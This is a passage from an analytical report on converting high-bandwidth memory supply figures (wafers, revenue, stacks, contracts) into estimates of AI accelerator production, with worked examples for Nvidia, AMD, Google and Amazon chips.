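| HBM's share of DRAM bits | 8% | 9% | 13% |
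| Wafer area per bit, compared with other DRAM | 2.5 times | 2.9 times | 2.9 times |

At the end of 2025, HBM used 18% of DRAM wafers to make 8% of DRAM bits, a ratio of 2.25. Other DRAM used the remaining 82% of wafers to make 92% of bits, a ratio of 0.89. Dividing 2.25 by 0.89 shows that HBM used about 2.5 times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM. The 2.25 ratio is lower because it compares HBM with an average that includes HBM itself.

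Micron's figure is somewhat higher. Its *Fiscal Q3 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024) put HBM3E's wafer use at about three times DDR5's for the same number of bits. Its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) repeated the ratio and added that it rises with each generation. By May 2026, Micron put the ratio at more than three. HBM's larger wafer area and lower yield may explain the factor. TrendForce's 2024 article put the wafer area of HBM at 60% more than that of other DRAM. Dividing 1.6 by a yield of 55% gives 2.9, or 2.6 if other DRAM has a yield of 90%.

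Micron compares HBM with DDR5 made on the same process, while TrendForce's shares compare it with all other DRAM. Some of that DRAM comes from older processes that fit fewer bits on a wafer, which makes HBM look less wasteful. This difference could account for most of the gap between 2.5 and 3.

The calculation also assumes that both of TrendForce's percentages cover the same companies. If the bit share covers the whole industry, and the top three make 90% of its bits, the ratio for 2025 falls from 2.5 to 2.25. The calculation further assumes that each year's wafers become bits in the same year. Many wafers that enter production in December become bits only in the following year, so the calculation overstates the ratio when HBM is growing. Because the shares are rounded, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.3 to 2.8 for 2025 and from 2.6 to 3.1 for 2026, so the apparent increase between those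 years may not be real.

### A trial estimate for 2025

The figures above are enough for a rough estimate of G in 2025. The average TSV capacity of 314,000 wafers a month comes to 3.77 million for the year, but the makers probably did not use all of it. Wang puts the top three's total DRAM capacity at 1.54 million wafers a month at the end of 2025. If TrendForce's 18% is HBM's share of that total, HBM used 277,000 wafers a month, or 78% of TSV capacity. TrendForce's wording could also mean 18% of all DRAM wafers worldwide, which would be 338,000 a month, or 95% of TSV capacity.

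Applying these two rates to the whole year gives 2.9 million to 3.6 million wafers. Each wafer could hold 520 HBM3E dies of 3 GB, or 1,560 GB in total. At a total yield of 50 to 60%, output was between 2.3 billion and 3.3 billion GB. The result would be lower if it accounted for production time, base dies, and the older 2 GB dies that some makers still sold.

Wang's forecast for 2025 was 23.7 billion gigabits, or 2.96 billion GB. The revenue method gives a lower figure of 2.4 billion GB, which is Micron's market figure of $35 billion divided by Wang's average price of $14.40 per GB. The two sources are much closer for 2024, when Wang's shipments multiplied by Wang's price come to $18.2 billion and Micron's figure was $18 billion.

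Both 2025 results fit within the wafer estimate. At the midpoint of the two wafer counts, producing 2.4 billion GB would require a total yield of 48%, and producing 2.96 billion GB would require 58%. Neither yield is implausible, so an analyst would have to know the actual yield to within a few percentage points to tell which result is right.

### When wafers and revenue disagree

The revenue method relies on price and market share, while the wafer method relies on yield, die area and unused capacity, so an error in any of these affects only one of the estimates. Agreement between the estimates is therefore some evidence for both, provided that their inputs come from different sources. TrendForce publishes wafer capacity, shipments and prices, and a comparison that takes all of these from TrendForce may only show that its figures are consistent with each other. Both methods also need the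 mix of HBM generations, and neither shows whether customers have put the memory into accelerators.

If the wafer estimate is higher, the usual causes are year-end rates, idle equipment and memory that customers have not approved, as with Samsung in 2025. The revenue estimate is then the better guide to shipments, provided the assumed price is accurate. If the revenue estimate is higher, the assumed price is probably too low, because makers cannot ship more memory than their wafers yield plus what they have in stock. The analyst should then lower the estimate to what the wafers allow.

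That limit will be most useful for 2027, when HBM prices rise sharply. TrendForce expects HBM's share of DRAM bits to rise from 9% at the end of 2026 to 13% a year later. If total DRAM output grows by 20%, as Micron forecast for 2026, HBM output would grow by about 73% between those dates. If revenue quadrupled over the same period, the average price would have more than doubled. HBM output may grow by less than 73%. In August, TrendForce (2026) reported that Nvidia was considering lower memory specifications for its Rubin Ultra accelerator, partly because the DRAM shortage would limit wafers for HBM and partly because yields of 12-layer HBM4E were still uncertain.

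## Converting gigabytes and stacks into numbers of chips

The revenue and wafer methods both produce a number of gigabytes. Dividing it by m, the memory per chip, gives a number of accelerators. Designers publish m for most products, but an analyst rarely knows how much of the memory went into each product. In 2026 Nvidia also began changing the amount of memory in products it had already announced.

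### Memory per chip in the main products

| Accelerator | Memory per chip | Stacks | HBM generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 5 | HBM3 |
| Nvidia H20 | 96 GB | 6 | HBM3 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 6 | HBM3E |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 8 | HBM3E |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 8 | HBM3E |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 8 | HBM4 |
| AMD MI350X and MI355X | 288 GB | 8 | HBM3E |
| AMD MI455X | 432 GB | 12 | HBM4 |
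| Google TPU v7 | 192 GB | 8 | HBM3E |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 96 GB | 4 | HBM3 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 144 GB | 4 | HBM3E |

The H100, H200 and H20 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300 to Blackwell. The capacities are the ones the chips' designers advertise, and Nvidia lists those of the H100, H200, B200 and B300 side by side. AMD announced a capacity of 432 GB for the MI455X, the successor to its MI350 series.

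Designers do not always state the number of stacks, but it can usually be found by dividing a chip's total memory by the size of a standard stack. The H100's 80 GB is five stacks of 16 GB, and Trainium3's 144 GB is four stacks of 36 GB. Sometimes more than one count fits, as with the B300, whose 288 GB could be eight stacks of 36 GB or twelve of 24 GB. Nvidia's article on the B300 lists eight 12-layer stacks, but a correction note at the bottom mentions 12 stacks. Eight must be right, because the article also gives the width of the memory connection as 8,192 bits, and each HBM3E stack provides 1,024.

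A chip's advertised capacity can be smaller than the memory in its package. The H200's six 24 GB stacks hold 144 GB, but Nvidia advertises 141 GB. The gap is wider in Nvidia's figures for eight-chip boards, which are 1.4 TB for the B200 and 2.1 TB for the B300. That is about 175 GB and 262 GB per chip, compared with 192 GB and 288 GB in the chip specifications. Since stacks come in fixed sizes, the missing gigabytes are probably in the package but unavailable to users. An analyst who took m from the board totals would count about 10% too many chips.

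Rubin is harder to interpret. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) reports that Nvidia cut the memory of its eight-chip Rubin system from 2.3 TB to 2 TB, or 250 GB per chip, and its memory bandwidth to 130 TB per second, or about 16 TB per second per chip. Nvidia lists 288 GB and 19.2 TB per second for each Rubin in its larger NVL72 system. Seven-eighths of those figures is 252 GB and 16.8 TB per second, so the chips in the smaller system may have only seven working stacks. If Nvidia leaves out the eighth stack, m is 252 GB. If the stack is present but disabled, m is still 288 GB, because the memory maker shipped that stack too.

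Analysts also need to check whether a published figure refers to packages, superchips or racks. Nvidia's Vera Rubin "superchip" contains two Rubin packages and 576 GB of HBM, and an NVL72 rack contains 72 packages. In December 2026 Nvidia announced it was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) converts this to 72,000 GPUs and 576,000 stacks a month, assuming that every rack is an NVL72. At 36 GB each, those stacks hold 20.7 million GB, or roughly 8 to 10% of the HBM that memory makers shipped in an average month of 2025.

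### Why the product mix matters most

One million B300s hold 288 million GB of memory, which would fill 3.6 million H100s. An analyst who knows the total gigabytes exactly, but not which products they went into, can therefore misjudge the number of chips by much more than the spread in the 2025 wafer estimate. That estimate ran from 2.3 billion to 3.3 billion GB, a factor of 1.4.

When a designer sells several products, m is their average, weighted by the number of chips:

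**m = (share of product A × memory of A) + (share of product B × memory of B) + …**

Epoch AI estimates that the B300 made up 63% of Nvidia's unit sales in the last quarter of 2025. If the rest were all B200s, the average chip had about 252 GB of memory, and a billion GB would be enough for 3.96 million chips. A B300 share of 50% would give 4.17 million chips, and a share of 80% would give 3.72 million. An error of this size in the mix changes the result by only about 6% because the two products have fairly similar amounts of memory, but mistaking B300s for H100s would change it far more.

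The shares in the formula must be shares of chips. Reports about HBM supply often give shares of memory instead, in which case the memory going to each type of chip has to be divided by that chip's capacity and the results added. Suppose half of the 288 million GB goes into B300s, which hold 288 GB each, and half into H100s, which hold 80 GB. That is enough for 500,000 B300s and 1.8 million H100s, or 2.3 million chips in total. Dividing all the memory by 184 GB, the simple average of the two capacities, would give only 1.57 million. The true average is 125 GB per chip, because most of the chips are H100s.

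Growth in memory use can be mistaken for growth in chip production. Epoch AI estimates that the value of the HBM Nvidia used nearly tripled between 2024 and 2025, from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion. Part of that increase came from Nvidia putting more memory in each accelerator.

TrendForce expected memory to rise also in the chips that Google, Amazon and other cloud companies design for themselves, from 96 or 192 GB per chip to 216 or 288 GB in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *HBM Demand for AI Server Compute ASICs to Grow 35x by 2028* (2026) forecasts that these chips will need 35 times as many gigabytes in 2028 as in 2024, and that the average memory per chip will grow almost fivefold. Dividing 35 by five gives about seven times as many chips, whereas an analyst who kept the 2024 average would forecast 35 times as many.

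The number of custom chips with little memory is also easy to underestimate. Epoch AI estimates Amazon's Trainium2 volumes in 2025 at 210,000, 250,000, 290,000 and 335,000 in successive quarters, or almost 1.1 million in total. At 96 GB each, these chips needed about 104 million GB. The same memory would have been enough for only 362,000 B300s.

### How Epoch AI separated H100s from H200s

Nvidia's accounts do not separate sales of the H100 from sales of the H200, which has 76% more memory. Epoch AI needed the split for an estimate of the total memory bandwidth of AI chips. It assumed that the H200's share of shipments followed a logistic curve, which starts slowly, rises steeply and then levels off:

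**share at time t = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))**

Here L is the level at which the share settles, t₀ is the time when it reaches half of L, and k sets how fast it rises. Epoch AI describes the curve by when H200s reached about half of shipments, how quickly their share rose from 20% to 80%, and where it levelled off.

Epoch AI drew values for these quantities at random to produce many possible curves. It gave more weight to the curves that came closer to six pieces of public evidence, and reported the weighted median with a 90% confidence interval. Four of the six pieces concern the H200's share in a particular quarter. The last two columns below show how each share affects the count.

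| Quarter | H200 share | Average memory per chip | Chips from 100 million GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2024 | 5% | 83 GB | 1.20 million |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 25% | 95 GB | 1.05 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 55% | 114 GB | 0.88 million |
| First quarter of 2025 | 85% | 132 GB | 0.76 million |

The number of chips that a given amount of memory could supply fell by 37% in nine months, while Nvidia reported a single category in its accounts throughout.

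These percentages are uncertain. TrendForce reported that the H200 entered mass production late in the second quarter of 2024, from which Epoch AI estimated a 5% share. For the third quarter, TrendForce wrote only that the H200's share was still limited. The fourth-quarter figure of 55% relies partly on a September 2024 forecast that the H200 would become Nvidia's main product, and the 85% on an assumption that customers had received nearly all their old H100 orders by early 2025. However, a moderate error in these shares has little effect on the chip count. If the fourth-quarter share was 45% instead of 55%, the same memory would be enough for about 6% more chips.

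The logistic shape adds little information. A simple curve that levels off at 100%, with k at about 1.5 per quarter and its midpoint just before the middle of the fourth quarter of 2024, gives shares of 6%, 22%, 56% and 86%, all within four percentage points of Epoch AI's figures. The curve mainly fills in the other quarters and carries the uncertainty through to the total.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips through October 2025. Epoch AI takes this to exclude China. The figure helps check the total number of Hoppers but doesn't separate H200s from other Hopper chips.

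Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia had produced about 2 million H200s. A US rule of January 2026 limits H200 exports to China to half of cumulative US sales, and Bloomberg reported that these exports could reach one million, which implies US sales of 2 million. Epoch AI finds this consistent with 1.3 million shipped chips plus the 700,000 that Reuters reported in Nvidia's inventory. But the limit is based on sales, so the unsold chips should be added to the 2 million. That would add about 99 million GB of memory to the estimate.

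This approach works best after a transition has finished. For the move from Blackwell to Rubin, nobody yet knows when the new product will reach half of shipments or where its share will level off. The share also may not follow an S-shape if a designer keeps selling an older product to customers who want it, or to countries where it cannot sell the newer one.

### When stacks and gigabytes give different answers

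The B200 and B300 both have eight stacks, but the B300's have 12 layers instead of 8. Moving from the B200 to the B300 therefore requires 50% more gigabytes for the same number of chips and stacks.

In 2026 some of SK hynix's customers began switching to shorter stacks to get more of them, according to *SK하이닉스 "HBM 12단→8단 하향은 공급 부족 때문…고객 주문 2배"* (권, 2026). The table shows what happens if a memory maker has 96 million good DRAM dies, each accelerator uses eight stacks, and nothing is lost in stacking or packaging.

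| | 12-layer HBM4 | 8-layer HBM4 | 8-layer HBM4E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per die | 3 GB | 3 GB | 4 GB |
| Memory per stack | 36 GB | 24 GB | 32 GB |
| Memory per chip | 288 GB | 192 GB | 256 GB |
| Dies per chip | 96 | 64 | 64 |
| Total memory | 288 million GB | 288 million GB | 384 million GB |
| Total stacks | 8 million | 12 million | 12 million |
| Accelerators | 1 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |

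With HBM4, switching from 12 layers to 8 leaves total gigabytes unchanged but raises the numbers of stacks and accelerators by half. Dividing gigabytes by 288 therefore still gives one million accelerators, which is 500,000 too few, while dividing stacks by eight gives the correct 1.5 million. With HBM4E, total gigabytes rise by a third, so dividing by 288 gives 1.33 million, which is still too low.

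Counting stacks works as long as the number per package stays the same, as it has from the B200 to the standard Rubin. Gigabytes are easier to estimate because the revenue and wafer methods produce them directly, and few sources publish total stack shipments. An analyst who has both figures can divide gigabytes by stacks to get the average capacity per stack. If that average falls from 36 GB towards 24 GB, customers are moving to shorter stacks or buying more of an older product, and the old value of m is no longer reliable.

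According to 董, SK hynix said that denser dies would offset much of the lost capacity and gave the example of moving from 12-layer HBM4 to 8-layer HBM4E. In the table, that move reduces the memory per chip by only 11%, compared with a third for a move to 8-layer HBM4.

Making 12 million stacks instead of 8 million takes 50% more base dies, as well as more assembly and testing. SK hynix says it has already included this in its production plans. Building the extra 500,000 accelerators also takes 50% more logic dies and packaging capacity, both of which were scarce in 2026. If supplies of both do not increase, shorter stacks will leave memory unused instead of producing more chips.

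Customers may also be choosing shorter stacks to save money. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, connects Nvidia's reported move to the price of memory. A designer that only wants to save money could buy a third fewer gigabytes and build the same number of accelerators, while one that cannot get enough memory would buy everything available and build more. SK hynix has an interest in the scarcity explanation because it implies that demand is still strong. Both motives may apply, so shorter stacks are somewhat weaker evidence of a memory shortage than they first appear. The formula works for a past period in either case if m is correct, but a forecast also requires an estimate of how many gigabytes the designer will buy.

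### Rubin Ultra's changing specification

Rubin Ultra, the accelerator that Nvidia plans to release after Rubin, shows how uncertain m can be before a product ships.

| Figure | Memory per chip | Chips from 1 billion GB |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's announcement | 1 TB | 1.0 million |
| TrendForce's expectation, June 2026 | 384 GB | 2.6 million |
| Test version, August 2026 | 256 GB | 3.9 million |
| Test version, August 2026 | 192 GB | 5.2 million |

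Nvidia first showed Rubin Ultra with four compute dies and 1 TB of HBM4E, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. In August, The Information reported that Nvidia was testing versions with 192 GB or 256 GB, some with fewer than the 16 stacks it had announced. Some used HBM4 instead of HBM4E. 권 (2026), in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*, notes that even the current Rubin has more memory than these test versions.

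The figures are easier to understand as stacks. With 4 GB dies, sixteen 16-layer stacks hold 1,024 GB, and sixteen 12-layer stacks hold 768 GB. TrendForce's 384 GB is half of that, which is consistent with eight 12-layer stacks. Eight 8-layer stacks hold 256 GB with HBM4E and 192 GB with HBM4, matching the two test versions.

This could mean that the package itself has become smaller. If Nvidia halved the number of compute dies per package along with the number of stacks, two new packages would provide roughly as much computing power as one old one. The number of accelerators would double without any increase in total computing power. Analysts comparing forecasts for Rubin Ultra should therefore check how many compute dies each forecaster expects in a package.

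The latest report, from late October 2026, is that Samsung and SK hynix aim to begin volume shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*). Each stack would hold 24 GB, so a package with eight stacks would have 192 GB and one with 16 would have 384 GB. The 192 GB version seems the better assumption for now because Nvidia has reportedly tested that capacity. But as of August, Nvidia had not settled the final specification, and it could still adjust the design before the planned release in the second half of 2027.

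The release date is also in dispute. SemiAnalysis reported that the rack for Rubin Ultra had been delayed to 2028, while Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that its roadmap was intact. A delay would leave more of the HBM shipped in 2027 for other products, such as the current 288 GB Rubin. A forecast for 2027 should therefore start with gigabytes and give a separate number of chips for each plausible specification and release date. For the same amount of memory, assuming TrendForce's 384 GB gives half as many Rubin Ultras as assuming 192 GB.

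### Why more chips do not always mean more computing power

Analysts often compare accelerators in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single H100. The table uses Nvidia's figures for FP8, a format that represents each number with eight bits. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.

| Accelerator | Chips from 288 million GB | FP8 petaflops per chip | Total in H100-equivalents |
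|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.6 million | 2 | 3.6 million |
| H200 | 2.0 million | 2 | 2.0 million |
| B200 | 1.5 million | 5 | 3.75 million |
| B300 | 1.0 million | 5 | 2.5 million |
| Rubin | 1.0 million | 17.5 | 8.75 million |

The B300 and Rubin have the same amount of memory, but Rubin has 3.5 times the FP8 computing power. The H200 has far more memory than the H100 and no more computing power. The H20 is a more extreme case, because Nvidia reduced its computing power to about 15% of the H100's to comply with US export rules. With 288 million GB, Nvidia could build 3 million H20s, but they would have only as much computing power as about 450,000 H100s. Rubins built with the same amount of memory would have almost 20 times as much computing power as the H20s.

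The number format also changes the comparison. In Nvidia's four-bit format, NVFP4, the B300 reaches 15 petaflops and the B200 reaches 10, so one million B300s match 1.5 million B200s, although they fall well behind them in FP8. Rubin's advantage over the B300 shrinks to 2.3 times for training in NVFP4. A total in H100-equivalents is therefore hard to interpret without the number format.

Even a correct total does not fully describe what the chips can do, because running a large AI model often depends on how much memory each chip has and how quickly the chip can read it. If a designer cuts memory from 288 GB to 192 GB per chip and leaves the compute dies unchanged, the same supply of memory supports 50% more computing power. But each chip can hold a third less of a model, so a large model may have to run across more chips.

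## Dividing the supply among chip designers and reading supply contracts

Memory per chip varies by designer, so an analyst has to divide global HBM shipments among designers before converting gigabytes into chips. In the formula, s is the designer's share of those shipments. Memory makers rarely name their customers, and designers do not publish how much HBM they buy, so the available shares are estimates.

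### Shares of the 2025 market

Epoch AI estimated the share of the world's HBM, by value, that each of four chip designers used in 2025, and compared its estimates with TrendForce's. The last column shows how a chip count would change if an analyst replaced Epoch AI's share with TrendForce's and changed nothing else.

| Designer | Epoch AI | TrendForce | Change in chip count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 69% | 68% | −1% |
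| AMD | 7% | 10% | +43% |
| Google | 8% | 9% | +13% |
| Amazon | 6% | 8% | +33% |
| Everyone else | 10% | 5% | −50% |

The choice between the two sources matters little for Nvidia but a great deal for AMD and Amazon, because a gap of two or three percentage points is large compared with a share of 6 or 7%. The sources' figures for how much memory went to everyone else also differ by a factor of two.

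Chip designers' shares of the HBM supply go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's share was only 46% in 2024, and an analyst who applied that figure to 2025 would have undercounted Nvidia's chips by a third.

Estimates also depend on whether a source assigns a chip to the company that commissions it or to that company's design partner. Broadcom helps design Google's TPUs and arranges their manufacture, and Amazon uses partners such as Marvell and Alchip. Epoch AI assigns the memory to Google and Amazon, while some analysts assign it to the partner. For example, JP Morgan estimates TSMC's 2025 packaging for Broadcom at 96,000 wafers, while Epoch AI estimates 81,000 for Google. Part of the gap may come from Broadcom's chips for other customers, such as Meta.

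### Whether the two estimates are independent

Epoch AI's shares come from its own chip counts. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2025) includes a breakdown of HBM demand by chip maker "Based on Chip Shipments". The 68% figure may come from this breakdown or from a different TrendForce model. If it comes from the breakdown, both firms started by counting chips, probably using much of the same public information, and their agreement mostly shows that they count Nvidia's chips in a similar way.

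This is a problem for anyone who wants to use HBM to check a chip count. If Epoch AI's count of Nvidia chips is 10% too high, its estimate of Nvidia's HBM share is also about 10% too high. Multiplying world HBM shipments by that share gives a new count with the same 10% error, which would seem to confirm the original count.

The memory makers' own sales provide a better check. TrendForce cites a Yonhap report, based on SK hynix data, that one customer accounted for 10.89 trillion won, or 27%, of the company's revenue in the first half of 2025. Industry insiders identified the customer as Nvidia. At then-current exchange rates, this was about $7.6 billion, equal to 53% of the $14.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the whole HBM market in those six months.

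Nvidia also bought from Micron, whose HBM revenue over the same months was roughly $2.8 billion, judging from its fiscal quarters. If all of that came from Nvidia, Nvidia's share rises to 72%. Samsung would add only a little more, because its 12-layer HBM3E was still struggling to pass Nvidia's tests. The range is wide, and SK hynix's figure may include other kinds of memory. However, the range does not depend on chip counts, and it includes Epoch AI's full-year figure of 69%.

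The same check gives less support to Epoch AI's estimate for 2024. Nvidia reportedly paid SK hynix about 10.9 trillion won ($8 billion) that year, while Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used $8.4 billion of HBM from all suppliers. That leaves only $0.4 billion for Samsung and Micron together. Nvidia may have bought other products from SK hynix or stockpiled some of the memory, but Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's 2024 share could also be somewhat low.

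### Shares of value and shares of gigabytes

The formula needs a share of gigabytes, and both published sets are shares of value. The conversion is:

**Share of gigabytes = share of value × average market price ÷ average price the designer paid**

As a hypothetical example, suppose the HBM market is worth $10 billion. One designer spends $7 billion at $16 per GB, and the others spend $3 billion at $12 per GB. The first designer gets 437.5 million GB and the others get 250 million. Its share is 70% by value but 64% by gigabytes, so applying the 70% to total gigabytes would overstate its memory, and therefore its chip production, by 10%.

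Nvidia moved to HBM3E early, while Amazon's Trainium2 used the older HBM3. Nvidia's share of gigabytes in 2025 was therefore probably a little lower than its share of value, and Amazon's a little higher. A large discount for Nvidia would have the opposite effect, but Epoch AI's model would not account for it because the model sets prices by HBM generation, not by customer.

An analyst who already has a figure for a designer's memory spending can skip the shares and divide it by the price the designer paid per gigabyte. But this does not solve the independence problem. Dividing Epoch AI's $24.3 billion for Nvidia by Epoch AI's prices returns the gigabytes that Epoch AI calculated from its chip count.

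### What the residual contains

The residual, which Epoch AI lists as "Other", is the estimated HBM supply left after subtracting the known designers' use. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used $12.1 billion of HBM in 2024 and $31.5 billion in 2025, which leaves $6.3 billion and $3.6 billion of the world market. Each of the residual's four possible components affects a chip count differently.

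Part of the residual is HBM bought by companies that Epoch AI doesn't track, and it represents real accelerators. TrendForce's bulletin names two such companies, Meta and Huawei, as emerging large buyers.

Unused supply matters more for packaging than for HBM. Epoch AI measures packaging supply by capacity, so an idle production line adds to the residual. It measures HBM supply by revenue, so an idle HBM line, which earns no revenue, does not add to it. In an estimate based on wafers or TSV capacity, however, idle HBM equipment could make up much of the residual.

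Nvidia and AMD report inventories, and Epoch AI counts the HBM it believes they contain as part of those companies' use. Manufacturing partners hold the equivalent stocks for Google and Amazon, so Epoch AI leaves them out and acknowledges that its figures for both companies are probably too low. The companies' shares are therefore not quite comparable, because only Nvidia's and AMD's include some memory waiting to go into chips.

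The residual is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either changes it a lot. If Epoch AI's HBM prices were 5% too low, the four designers' true share in 2025 would be about 94%, not 90%, and the residual would shrink by nearly half. That error alone could explain most of the gap between Epoch AI's residual of 10% and TrendForce's 5%.

Converting the residual into a number of chips adds more uncertainty because the memory per chip is unknown. At Wang's average price of $14.40 per GB, $3.6 billion buys 250 million GB, enough for about 870,000 accelerators with 288 GB each or 2.6 million with 96 GB. If the residual is entirely stock and error, it represents no accelerators. An analyst should report the residual on a separate line instead of dividing it among the known designers, because dividing it would assume that they had used all the memory.

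### Yearly and multi-year contracts

Shares describe memory that makers have already sold. For future years, the main public evidence is contracts, which come in two kinds.

Yearly agreements, such as the 2027 ones that 박 reports at SK hynix, set the volume and price of HBM for the following year. They are good evidence that the memory has buyers because they cover HBM specifically and start soon, but SK hynix has not published the volume or price.

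Long-term agreements (LTAs) are newer and last several years. SK hynix has signed them with 14 customers, covering more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. According to 권 and 박, the agreements usually last five years, some customers have asked for longer, and deposits help ensure that planned purchases become real orders.

That capacity includes ordinary memory. HBM takes up only about 22% of DRAM wafers at the three largest makers. If SK hynix's proportion is also well under half, contracts for half its capacity could include all of its HBM or none of it. Nam describes all 14 customers as cloud providers, while 권 and 박 write only that large cloud companies are among them. Cloud companies need HBM if they design their own accelerators, but they also buy huge amounts of ordinary server memory, so knowing who the customers are doesn't show how much HBM the contracts include.

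Micron's contracts show the same mixture. Fortune (2026) describes 16 five-year agreements that run through 2030. The customers include four large cloud companies and nine automotive suppliers, and the automotive suppliers are unlikely to be buying HBM. The contracts are take-or-pay, so a customer must pay for the agreed volume even if it does not want the memory. Prices can move between a floor and a ceiling. Micron had collected $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay.

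Some of this money appears in Micron's accounts as customer contract liabilities, which are payments for goods that Micron still has to deliver. Silicon Almanac lists the noncurrent part, due more than a year later, at $12.9 billion on September 3, 2026, up from $142 million a year earlier. This 90-fold rise is strong evidence that customers are committing money earlier, but it does not measure how much memory they will get. The $12.9 billion would correspond to $129 billion of memory if deposits were 10% of the purchase price, but only about $26 billion if they were 50%.

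The table compares what the two kinds of contract settle, as far as the companies have disclosed.

| | Yearly HBM agreement | Long-term agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Memory product | HBM, though the type of stack may change | May cover several kinds of memory |
| Chip that will use it | Not public | Not public |
| Price | Agreed for the year | Moves within an agreed range |
| Cancellation | Terms not public | Deposits or take-or-pay terms make it costly |
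| Delivery | During the year | Spread over about five years |

Even a yearly agreement may not fully settle which product is delivered, since customers may still switch from 12-layer HBM4 to 8-layer HBM4E. A customer that switched but kept its order at 8 million stacks would receive 256 million GB instead of 288 million. To get the original 288 million GB, it would need 9 million stacks, enough for 12.5% more accelerators with the usual eight stacks each.

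### Nvidia's purchase commitments

Nvidia publishes its purchase commitments under these contracts. Its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reports that supply and capacity commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, "primarily related to the procurement of memory". They had reached $390 billion by the end of its third quarter on October 25, 2026, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing.

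It is easy to read too much into these numbers, which cover more than HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* treats the whole second-quarter increase as memory, although an increase that is "primarily" memory could be 60% memory or 95%. The agreements in Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026) cover substrates, packaging, wafers and assembly. Nvidia also buys memory other than HBM for its Vera processors and graphics cards. The even larger figure of $540 billion in Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) includes commitments to customers as well as suppliers.

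Nvidia's supply commitments overlap with the memory makers' order books, so adding the two together would count the same memory twice. 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달*, attributes the $279 billion in commitments mainly to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron.

A rise in dollars may also come from higher prices. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further the following year, according to Manufacturing Dive. The increase from $279 billion to $390 billion could reflect more memory, higher memory prices, contracts for later years, or other purchases.

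Of the $279 billion, $92 billion fell in the last half of fiscal 2027, which ends in January 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028, $88 billion in fiscal 2029, and $12 billion after that. Nvidia can still place more orders, so the drop from $92 billion in half a year to $87 billion in a full year does not mean that it expects to buy less.

Only part of the $92 billion will turn into chips sold in that half-year. Nvidia's revenue and profit margins, including its forecast for the fourth quarter, imply that everything it sells in those six months will cost about $66 billion to produce. Much of the remainder probably pays for parts for products Nvidia will sell later.

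The $87 billion for fiscal 2028, which is close to calendar 2027, shows how little we can infer about chips from dollar amounts. The assumptions below are invented, but Nvidia's filing doesn't rule out any of them.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Part spent on HBM | 30% | 70% |
| Price per GB | $50 | $20 |
| HBM bought | 522 million GB | 3,045 million GB |
| Memory per chip | 288 GB | 192 GB |
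| Accelerators | 1.8 million | 15.9 million |

The high case is almost nine times the low case, before accounting for failed packages or orders Nvidia had not yet placed in July.

### From "sold out" to a number of chips

SK hynix says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029, but this includes both volume under signed LTAs and demand that customers are still negotiating. The signed agreements cover only "more than half" of capacity in 2027 and 2028, so a large part of the sold-out volume may not be under a long-term contract yet. Requests beyond what the company can supply do not increase the number of chips produced, and some may be duplicate orders.

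Even if a memory maker has signed orders for its entire supply, we cannot tell from that alone how much it sold. It would be sold out whether its supply was 800 million GB or 1,000 million GB. The first amount is enough for 2.8 million accelerators at 288 GB each, and the second is enough for 5.2 million at 192 GB each.

Evidence from 2025 supports this caution. SK hynix and Micron had reportedly sold out their 2025 HBM supply too, yet estimates of world HBM shipments for that year still differ by almost a quarter.

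"Sold out" does support a narrower inference. If customers take everything a maker can produce, the maker should hold little finished memory in stock and leave little approved capacity idle. An analyst can then treat the output calculated from wafers and yield as a fair estimate of shipments.

The inference gets weaker for later years because supply and demand can both change. SK hynix plans to open the clean rooms of its new factories in stages and install equipment according to demand, so its output for 2029 is not yet fixed. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, as investors worried that spending on AI would slow.

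Memory markets have turned quickly before. Silicon Almanac notes that in November 2018 the trade statistics group WSTS forecast a 0.3% fall in memory revenue for 2019, and revenue actually fell 32.6%. Deposits and take-or-pay terms should make customers slower to cancel this time, but no public filing shows how much a customer would lose by cancelling an HBM order. A forecast for 2027 can reasonably assume that makers will sell all the HBM they produce, but a forecast for 2029 should include at least one case in which customers delay or renegotiate their orders and SK hynix installs less equipment.

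## Correcting for time lags, inventories and double counting

An analyst who knows how much HBM a designer bought still has to find out where it went. Much of it is in chips that customers already have. The rest may be in a warehouse, on a packaging line, in unsold finished chips, or in packages that failed.

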